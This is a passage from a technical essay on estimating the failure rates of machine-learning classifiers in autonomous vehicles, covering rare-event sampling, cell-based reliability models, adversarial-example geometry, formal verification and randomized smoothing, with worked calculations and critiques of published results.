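Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the system, are an even less reliable surrogate because they depend on how cautious the driver is. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and concluded that the forecasts could help companies plan their tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that such a trend is unsuitable for safety claims. Surrogates are still useful for finding problems early, since a sudden rise in near misses deserves investigation whatever the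 exact ratio of near misses to accidents.

### Sampling and searching for rare failures

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations more frequent than they are in traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure by how likely the situation is in use, relative to how likely it was in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ I(x) × Op(x)/g(x)

As before, I(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The new term, g(x), is the distribution the testers drew their situations from.

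Suppose that in traffic, someone steps out from behind a van in one of every 10,000 encounters. Testers simulate 1,000 such encounters and 1,000 ordinary ones, and the car fails in 100 of the van encounters and none of the others. Testers weight each failure by the van encounters' share of traffic divided by their share of the simulation, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or one in 100,000 encounters. Without importance sampling, testers would need about 10 million encounters to see 100 failures.

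The estimate depends on how often people are assumed to step out. If they do so three times as often, the failure rate from this cause is three times as high. The car's safety in ordinary encounters is also largely an assumption. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 ordinary encounters without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which is 300 times the estimate. The method saves testing only if the testers already know which situations produce nearly all the failures.

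Multilevel splitting, which Zhao and colleagues mention in their work on the pmi, divides a rare event into more frequent stages. Suppose the gap to a pedestrian falls below 5 metres in 1% of runs. Testers restart the simulation from those moments, and the gap falls below 2 metres in 1% of the new runs. They restart again, and 1% of those runs end in a collision. The collision probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 10,000 runs per stage, testers would see about 100 events at each stage, while ordinary simulation would take 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions. The method works well if danger builds up gradually. If most collisions involve people who appear suddenly at close range, the restarted runs may contain very few of those collisions.

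Adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. It is good at finding failures, but the share of searched cases that fail is not a failure rate, because the search favours difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, deliberately looked for test data that lowered measured performance, and found it for a stop-sign recogniser and a system that finds railway tracks in images. Developers can use such failures to improve a system. But a search that finds no failures may mean either that the system is safe or that the search is poor.

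Simulation also has to be realistic. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but had also made it more important that the test software and the test oracle (whatever determines the correct output) be trustworthy. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits the main cause of fatal failures, running it more times cannot remove that doubt.

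### Dividing the claim among components

Redundancy appears to save even more testing. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. The system takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure in one hour is

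3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

By the 3/n rule, 3 million runs without a failure, which take 35 days, are enough to establish the one-in-a-million failure rate for a version. Demonstrating the system's failure rate directly would take about 32,000 years.

Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. Testing for independence brings back the original problem, because joint failures must be as rare as system failures. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Someone who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

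Experiments gave good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input. They also report that using several versions improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent.

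### Evidence after a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the version of the software that the claim covers. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any input, including inputs that the old version handled correctly.

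Discarding all earlier evidence after an update would be too strict if most updates are small, but carrying it over requires confidence that the update did no harm. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's fatality rate was at most half the human rate, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Whether or not these judgements are independent, she can be at least 95% + 90% − 100% = 85% confident that the new version's rate is at most half the human rate.

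If she uses this 85% as the prior in the CBI formula, she needs about 222 million further miles without a fatal failure to be 95% confident that the new version is no worse than human drivers. That is only a fifth less than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If she were 99% confident that the update did no harm, 35 million miles would be enough.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend CBI to this problem by using partial beliefs about the failure rates before and after a change. They also suggest that the rate could be treated as roughly constant if a separate safety system prevents most dangerous failures and doesn't change, because updates to the machine-learning software may then have little effect on the overall rate. But they note that an update can change which failures the safety system has to handle.

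A record of steady improvement is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that reliability may not improve with every version, so each version still needs some road testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe large programs that eventually reached a point where another fix was as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it.

Companies can also release each version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that uses CBI to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the fleet will operate without a failure over a set future period. The fleet starts with limited exposure, and this limit rises as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

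Limiting the miles driven in the first stage reduces the possible harm, but the company also learns less. If a new version were ten times as deadly as human drivers, a first stage of one million miles would cause about 0.1 deaths on average. But if an assessor starts with 90% confidence, as in the earlier example, a million miles without a fatal failure would raise the guaranteed confidence to only 90.1%.

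## Why testing cannot cover a high-dimensional input space

Three million independent tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in a million, whether each input is a pair of numbers or an image with six million values, because the calculation uses only the number of tests and failures. If a classifier gets 2% of 10,000 random images wrong, the standard error of that rate is 0.14 percentage points, as it would be for two-dimensional inputs. Dimension therefore doesn't affect the number of tests needed if the tester can draw inputs at random from the operational profile and find out the correct answer for each one.

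The number of dimensions matters to testers who want more than an average. They may want to check every kind of input, calculate how likely a given input is, label inputs that nobody has recorded, or find rare regions where the classifier fails. Random sampling is poor at finding failures. *DeepSample* (2024) notes that when a classifier is accurate, people spend most of their time labelling images that it got right. At an error rate of 0.1%, labelling 10,000 randomly sampled images reveals about ten errors.

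### Counting cells

The simplest way to cover an input space is to divide it into cells and run a test in each one. With ten intervals per axis, a two-dimensional space has 10² = 100 cells. The handwritten digits in the MNIST benchmark are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so their input space has 784 dimensions. The same division gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

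Coarser cells hardly help, because dividing each axis into only two intervals, dark and light, still leaves 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. MNIST has 70,000 images, which can occupy at most 70,000 of those cells.

### A reliability model built from cells

Zhao and colleagues developed a model that uses cells to estimate the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). An ordinary test checks only the recorded images. Their model also checks whether the classifier remains correct when those images change slightly. It has four steps:

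1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the operational profile, Op_i.
3. Estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell, λ_i.
4. Multiply the two and add up the results.

pmi = Σ Op_i × λ_i

The division works only if different classes keep a minimum distance from each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call this property r-separation: any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They define distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured it in four datasets:

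| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Size of change in typical robustness tests |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024) also found well-separated classes in Tiny ImageNet, with four such duplicates among 40,000 images.

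Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the distributions behind them. Standard datasets are clean and rarely include a dog that looks like a cat, whereas real roads have half-hidden cyclists and pedestrians at dusk. The smallest distance in a dataset can also shrink, but not increase, as more examples are added.

Separation between classes also helps less than it seems to. With hundreds of pixels, almost any two images differ a lot in at least one pixel, even if they show the same digit. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to an image from another class than to any other image of its own. A cell small enough to exclude other classes will therefore usually contain at most one recorded image, whose label is a poor guide to the neighbouring cells.

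### The two-dimensional test

Zhao and colleagues first applied the model to a problem set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which could represent red and green traffic lights. They used the smallest distance between points with different labels to estimate a separation of 0.004013. They then divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.

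To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps. In one dimension, the estimated density at x is

Op(x) = (1/(n·h)) × Σ K((x − X_j)/h)

where X_1 to X_n are the recorded points, K is the shape of the bump and h its width. A cell's share is the density at its centre multiplied by its area, 0.000016. The researchers then drew random points within each cell and counted how many the classifier got wrong. If a cell has a density of 2 and the classifier is wrong for 5% of the points in it, the cell adds 2 × 0.000016 × 0.05 = 0.0000016 to the pmi.

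The estimated pmi was 0.0049. The average error rate with equal weight for every cell was lower, at 0.0030, because most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, which runs through the busiest part of the square. Zhao and colleagues also tested two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense:

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
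| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

For the Siemens problem, the estimate is only about a quarter of the test error. This is puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues assume the data come from the operational profile, in which case the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of the pmi. They take the low cell error rates as a sign that the classifier is robust.

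Another explanation is how the model treats empty cells. If a cell contains no recorded point, the model takes the classifier's most common answer in that cell as the correct label. A classifier that is wrong everywhere in an empty cell therefore gets an error rate of zero there. The gap between test error and estimated pmi is largest for the sparse data, which should leave the most cells empty, and smallest for the dense data. One would expect this pattern if empty cells hide errors, though three datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

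The published upper limit on the pmi is also doubtful. The formula for a one-sided 97.5% limit is

upper limit = estimate + 1.96 × √variance

The paper gives a limit of 0.004899 for the Siemens problem, but with the published variance of 0.000004 it should be 0.0088. The published limit is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. Even the higher limit would not account for wrong labels in empty cells.

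### From points to images

The model can't be applied to images in this form because there are too many cells. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses each image into a few numbers and the other reconstructs the image from them. The compressed images are points in a latent space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

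They divided the latent space into cells, estimated the operational profile there, and ranked the cells by probability. They then tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. To test a cell, they turned points from it back into images and measured how often random pixel changes led to a wrong answer. At 0.43 seconds per cell, the MNIST test takes about 20 hours.

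The latent values of such a network mostly lie between −3 and 3. With cells about 0.1 wide, even eight dimensions contain 60⁸ cells, or about 170 trillion. Roughly one in a billion of these has been tested, though the tested cells may still contain much of the probability because images cluster in parts of the space.

For MNIST, the estimated pmi was 0.037 and the test error was 0.024; for CIFAR-10, the estimated pmi was 0.234 and the test error was 0.085. Zhao and colleagues gave no variance for either pmi estimate, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the pmi from these figures.

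Such a limit would also depend on the untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the operational profile and assuming that the classifier is always wrong in the rest. With an error rate of 0.037 in the tested cells, this would give a pmi of about 0.047. If the tested cells covered only half of the profile, the same assumption would give a pmi of about 0.52, which is too high to be useful.

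### The assumed noise

Within each tested region, the model assumes uniform noise, in which every pixel value changes independently and all changes up to a set size (the radius) are equally likely. The result looks like static on an old television. For one CIFAR-10 image, Dong and colleagues found that 42% of such changes at a radius of 0.1 caused an error. A camera in good light produces far less noise, so for ordinary photographs like those in CIFAR-10, the test error of 8.5% is a better forecast than the estimated pmi of 23%.

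The same assumption can also make a classifier look too good, because it makes some common changes very unlikely to be sampled. A shadow that slightly lowers every pixel value is within the tested region, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The probability that independent noise lowers all of them is 1 in 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so the test will almost certainly miss a failure caused by shadows.

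Dong and colleagues later changed the method for images. Instead of testing only the most probable cells, they test randomly chosen regions around recorded images and weight the results by the estimated operational profile. This also provides a variance. They applied the new method to classifiers with ordinary training and with adversarial training:

| Classifier | Test error | Estimated pmi, Zhao and colleagues | Estimated pmi, Dong and colleagues |
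|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

For MNIST, the new estimate is 77 times lower than the old one, although the test error is the same. The two methods differ in several ways, so the change can't be attributed to noise alone. But an estimate that varies this much with the method can't yet support a safety claim.

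The MNIST figure may be low partly because the new method counts frequency twice. Suppose 90% of recorded images are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type, and each type occupies the same volume of latent space. Random selection already picks nine common images for every rare one. Weighting by density then gives each common image nine times the weight of a rare one, so rare images make up 1/82 of the total weight instead of 1/10. If the classifier mislabels 0.1% of common images and 10% of rare ones, the true error rate is 1.1%, but the weighted estimate is 0.22%.

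For CIFAR-10, the choice between the two classifiers depends on how common noise is. Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated pmi by more than two-thirds. If the test error applies to clean images and the estimated pmi to noisy ones, adversarial training is better only if more than about a quarter of the images in use are noisy.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on CORONET, a decision tool for cancer patients with COVID-19 that has only 11 inputs. The estimated reliability fell as they increased the radius of the noise. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 ordinary random samples, which suggests that the calculation works for a modest number of dimensions once the noise is specified. This agreement doesn't show that the specified noise matches the variation among real patients.

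Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews 15 papers with methods for estimating error rates under random changes to the input. He argues that the distribution of changes should come from the operational profile, and the radius that bounds them from the system's specification and the test oracle. Most of the methods still use pixel noise, although two estimate the effect of changes such as rotation. At the time of the review, no benchmark existed for comparing the estimators.

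### Estimating how likely an image is

To weight a cell, testers need the probability density of the operational profile there. This is much harder to estimate than an average error rate. For smooth densities, the typical error of kernel density estimation shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)), where n is the number of recorded inputs and d the number of dimensions. The table shows how much more data testers need to halve the error:

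| Dimensions | Factor for halving the error of the density | Factor for halving the error of an average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 784 | about 10¹¹⁸ | 4 |

The recordings don't need labels, so they are much cheaper to collect, and a fleet can record millions of images. But it can't record 10¹¹⁸ times as many, so estimating the density directly from pixels is infeasible without strong assumptions about its shape.

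Compression makes the estimate feasible, but it can remove information that affects the classifier. In their underwater study, Dong and colleagues reduced each image from 196,608 values to eight. The reconstructed images preserved the objects' main features but blurred the background. If the original background causes the detector to fail, testing around the reconstructed image may miss the failure.

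The profile can also change over time. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the density during operation and detecting sudden changes with statistical methods. A fleet entering a new city would still have little data from there at first, when the estimate matters most.

### Labelling empty cells

A tester who generates a new image needs to determine its correct label, which is known as the oracle problem. If the image is a slightly changed copy of a recorded one, the original label usually still applies, but a cell without any recorded image has no label to reuse. Dong and colleagues expect most cells to remain empty forever, because only a small share contain physically plausible images.

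The classifier's majority vote is a weak substitute. Suppose the correct answer in an empty cell is "red", and the classifier can answer only "red" or "green":

| Share of answers that are "red" | Label chosen by vote | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Red | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | Red | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | Green | 70% | 30% |
| 0% | Green | 100% | 0% |

With two classes, the estimate can never exceed 50%, and it is most misleading where the classifier is most consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues have to assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest having people label images in those regions, which testers would first have to find.

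People can also disagree with the label that an altered image inherits from the recorded one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits to make them look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, the same radius that Dong and colleagues used. People agreed on a different digit from the original in 21% of cases with an automated method and 26% with manual editing. At a radius of 0.4, the figure for manual editing was 88%.

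This shows that a region smaller than the separation measured in the dataset can still contain images with different correct labels. The effect on the estimated pmi is probably small, because random noise would almost never turn a 3 into a 5. Mixed labels matter more for a claim about every possible image in the region, because a classifier that gave them all the same label would be wrong about some.

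Many real scenes have more than one correct label. Dong and colleagues removed all images with several labels before estimating the distance between classes for their underwater vehicle. This made the calculation possible, but a camera on a road records several road users at once, so an estimate that excluded such images would exclude most traffic.

More recent methods try to keep generated images realistic. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a recorded image and moves its latent point towards examples of other classes. Methods that work in latent space typically produce more realistic images than those that alter pixels directly. To avoid invalid tests, the paper limits how much the new image may differ in meaning from the original, but it measures that difference with a neural network's internal representation. It acknowledges that inconsistencies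 can arise near ambiguous predictions, where testers most need a reliable label.

### Finding regions of failure

When inputs have many dimensions, a region of failures can span most of the range of each dimension and still be very hard to find by random testing. Suppose a classifier fails whenever every pixel value lies within a range covering 90% of the possible values. With two pixels, the failures fill 81% of the input space, but with 784 pixels they fill only about 10⁻³⁶ of it. A tester generating uniformly random images would almost never produce one that falls in this region.

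Most of those random images would be meaningless static, so a tester should search near plausible images instead. Multilevel splitting can make rare failures there much easier to find. It works in stages, each starting from the samples in the previous stage that came closest to failing. If failures have a probability of 1 in N, ordinary sampling needs on the order of N samples to find one, while splitting that keeps a tenth of the samples at each stage needs about log₁₀ N stages.

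Dong and colleagues estimated a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for inputs near one MNIST image. Ordinary sampling would need more than a billion billion tests to find a failure. Splitting, which samples in stages, would need about 18,000 tests at 1,000 per stage. But the estimate assumes uniform noise, and nobody could check that real noise follows this distribution closely enough to justify such a small figure.

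Splitting also explores only the regions that testers choose. If they draw 70,000 regions at random from the operational profile and find no failures, up to about one region in 23,000 could still contain failures under the 3/n rule. Testing each region more thoroughly would not change this limit. A van with an unusual paint scheme may be so far from every recorded image that no amount of noise added to the recorded vans would produce it.

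### Natural images and low dimensions

A serious objection to the counting argument is that almost all of the 10⁷⁸⁴ cells contain static, and a camera never records most of them. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and objects change in limited ways. When a face turns, smiles or moves into shadow, its pixels don't vary independently. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The number of dimensions of that surface is called the intrinsic dimension.

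*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. ImageNet pictures with 150,528 values have an estimated intrinsic dimension of only 26 to 43. In the paper's experiments, the number of training images a classifier needed depended strongly on the intrinsic dimension and very little on the number of pixels. This helps explain why image classifiers work despite having so many input values.

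Even if images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the full input space, testing cannot cover that surface completely, because the number of samples needed to learn it grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10²⁶ cells for 26 dimensions and 10⁴³ for 43. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, or roughly one per 10²⁰ cells even with 26 dimensions.

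Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the method and the image resolution. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses diffusion models to estimate that MNIST has about 97 dimensions at 28 by 28 pixels and 30 at 12 by 12. Zhao and colleagues compressed the same digits to eight numbers, which may be enough to reconstruct a recognisable digit. If the higher estimate is closer to the truth, however, those eight numbers leave out most of the ways the images vary.

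Zhao and colleagues answer the low-dimension argument differently. They accept that compression can help estimate the operational profile, but say it can't reduce the number of cells to test, because testers must check robustness in pixel space. Two images with the same latent point can differ in their pixels, and the model may classify them differently. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause errors.

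This answer is convincing for a claim that no image close to a given one causes a failure, but less so for an estimate of the average error rate. If engineers know how a camera's noise is distributed, they can add random noise to random images and count the errors, without testing every combination. The hard part is then getting the distribution of scenes and noise right, and the number of pixels matters much less.

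Latent spaces can still help testers notice gaps in a test set. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) proposes a measure of how widely the test images of each class are spread in a trained network's latent space. A test set with a thousand nearly identical pedestrians would score poorly despite its size. However, the measure depends on how the network represents images. If the network represents a person in a wheelchair the same way as a person on a chair, the test set could lack one of them without affecting the score.

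### Replacing cells with categories

Dividing the operational profile into a few named categories can also keep it manageable. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It divides tasks into domains such as law and coding, and into subdomains such as Python and C++, then weights the error rate in each by its share of use. Results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain. The method uses a set of prior distributions rather than a single one, and reports the range of results.

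The method also estimates the probability of completing a series of future tasks without failure, which is often more useful than an error rate. At a pmi of 0.0049, the estimate for the Siemens problem, the chance of classifying 100 independent inputs all correctly is only 61%.

Testers can label a sample from each category without defining a probability density over every possible text or image. But the calculation treats tasks within a category as independent random draws, so the sample must represent actual use. If 1% of Python tasks involve a library that the model always gets wrong, testers could not detect this failure from an overall Python error rate of 2%.

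## Failures close to correct inputs and the limits of formal proof

A classifier can correctly label nearly every noisy copy of a photograph and still mislabel an image that looks identical to the original. Such images, called adversarial examples, exist even when nobody is attacking the system. Simple geometry largely explains why they are so close to the original.

### How far away the nearest error is

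With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the distance between two images is here the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each value, and suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Noise then causes an error only if it moves the image far enough in one direction, straight towards the boundary. The movement in that direction is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many other directions there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate under noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Rearranging this gives the relation used by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*:

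d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away from the original image. The noise typically has a length of σ√n, where n is the number of values, so most noisy copies are about 39 away. The classifier therefore correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies at that distance but misclassifies an image only 0.23 away. Changing 3,500 of the values by one brightness level out of 255 moves an image about 0.23.

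The number of dimensions affects only the length of the noise. With three values instead of 150,528, the noise would typically have a length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy copies.

Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error away very slowly:

| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
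| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

The classifier would need an error rate of about 10⁻²³ for the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, and no test could confirm a rate that low.

Real networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The relation predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. A search for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the relation can overestimate the distance to the nearest error if it is applied to only one kind of error.

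A theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as the theorem allows. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image. A classifier that failed only when the noise was unusually large could have a 1% error rate and no error within a distance of 38 from the clean image. The evidence that real networks have errors so close to clean images comes from experiments.

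### Two spheres and real images

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier must determine which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. A directed search then found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

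Their theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere. In n dimensions, the limit is roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

With an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this distance is 0.10, and with one error in ten million it is still only 0.23. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Even if all the errors were in one cap around a pole, a cap with 1% of the surface would reach down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, close to most other points.

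Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and in all of them the errors were about as far from correct inputs as the theorem allows. But the theorem sets no limit for a classifier that makes no errors. One design, with a structure suited to spheres, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points. With only a million, 325 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong, but its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, too low for random testing to distinguish it from the perfect version.

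Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the sphere result may not apply to them. Gilmer and colleagues examined this with MNIST, whose images vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from an average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows classifiers whose errors are much farther away, even if they are no less frequent. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related limit for any boundary shape, but only for classes that take up enough of the space. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

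It also matters whether the nearby errors are images that could occur. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they knew which images were possible. When they restricted the search to possible images, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between classes, where a person would also find the decision difficult. In the spheres task, all the errors were valid inputs. Neither task shows what proportion of the errors near photographs of streets would be images that could occur.

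### Whether nearby errors matter without an attacker

An attacker needs only one error, so a security engineer has to care about the one nearest to a correctly handled input. There is much less reason to worry about that error if the camera is affected only by random noise. If one noisy frame in a million causes an error, that rate already includes the nearby error, and learning how close it is doesn't increase the risk.

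However, many changes in use are not random. Brightening every value of the 224 by 224 image by 0.01 moves the image by 3.9. If the direction of this change were unrelated to the direction of the boundary, the image would move only about 0.01 towards the boundary. But if the two directions had a correlation of 0.06, it would move 0.23 towards the boundary and reach it. A badly adjusted camera would make the same change in every frame, so the error would persist.

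Such changes occur without any attacker, for example through image compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and tested it on pictures with severe noise. It classified 57% of them correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although people can hardly tell the compressed and uncompressed versions apart.

This justifies measuring the distance to the nearest error as a warning sign, but not optimising that distance alone. Adversarial training increased the distance on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from about 85% to 55%. On ImageNet, training on noise raised average accuracy over the tested kinds of image damage from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Cars encounter fog more often than adversarial attacks, so a developer should not give up accuracy in fog for gains elsewhere without knowing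 how often each condition occurs.

### What a proof covers

A search that finds no errors may have missed some. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a stated region contains none. The usual region is a box around one image, in which every pixel value may change by at most a radius ε. If the proof succeeds, the classifier gives the same answer for every image in the box, including the vast majority that could never be tested one by one.

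The main technique is bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values at each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. A hypothetical network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how it works:

- A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score = A − B − 0.5

A positive score means "pedestrian". For the image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, A is 1.0, B is 0.2 and the score is 0.3.

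If each input can change by up to 0.05, x₁ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ is between 0.35 and 0.45. A is therefore at least 0.9 and B at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. The answer is "pedestrian" for every input in these ranges.

With a radius of 0.1, A is at least 0.8 and B at most 0.4, which gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the score. This bound is inconclusive because it combines A's minimum, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with B's maximum, which requires x₁ = 0.7. Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping A and B as formulas in x₁ and x₂. As long as both neurons are active, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1 in this box.

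| Radius | Lower bound from ranges alone | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

At a radius of 0.12, x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so B may be active or zero. A tool can enclose both possibilities between straight lines, which is fast but imprecise. It can also split the problem and prove each case separately, which gives the exact answer here. But 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases, and image classifiers have far more than 30. At a radius of 0.20, the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2 is a counterexample to the claim.

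Even a successful proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the box of inputs being checked. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost, the proof may show that it makes the same mistake for every input in the box.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons. It creates many noisy copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of all possible noisy copies get this answer, and p is more than half, the vote can't change within a distance of

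σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the same relation as for a flat boundary, with p = 1 − μ. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so the formula gives a guaranteed distance.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can test every possible noisy copy. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 10,000 random copies all get the same answer. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.25 × 3.43 = 0.86. If a million copies all got the same answer, the distance would be 1.13, so a hundred times as much computing increases it by only about a third.

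The method works with networks of any size, but the network must be able to recognise very noisy images. It is also slow. At 100 images per second, 10,000 copies take 100 seconds, far too long for a moving car unless it processes many copies in parallel. The certificate covers the vote, so it does not apply to a car that runs the network once per frame. A distance of 0.86 is also small, equal to about half a brightness level per value when spread evenly over all 150,528 values.

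### What verification tools can prove

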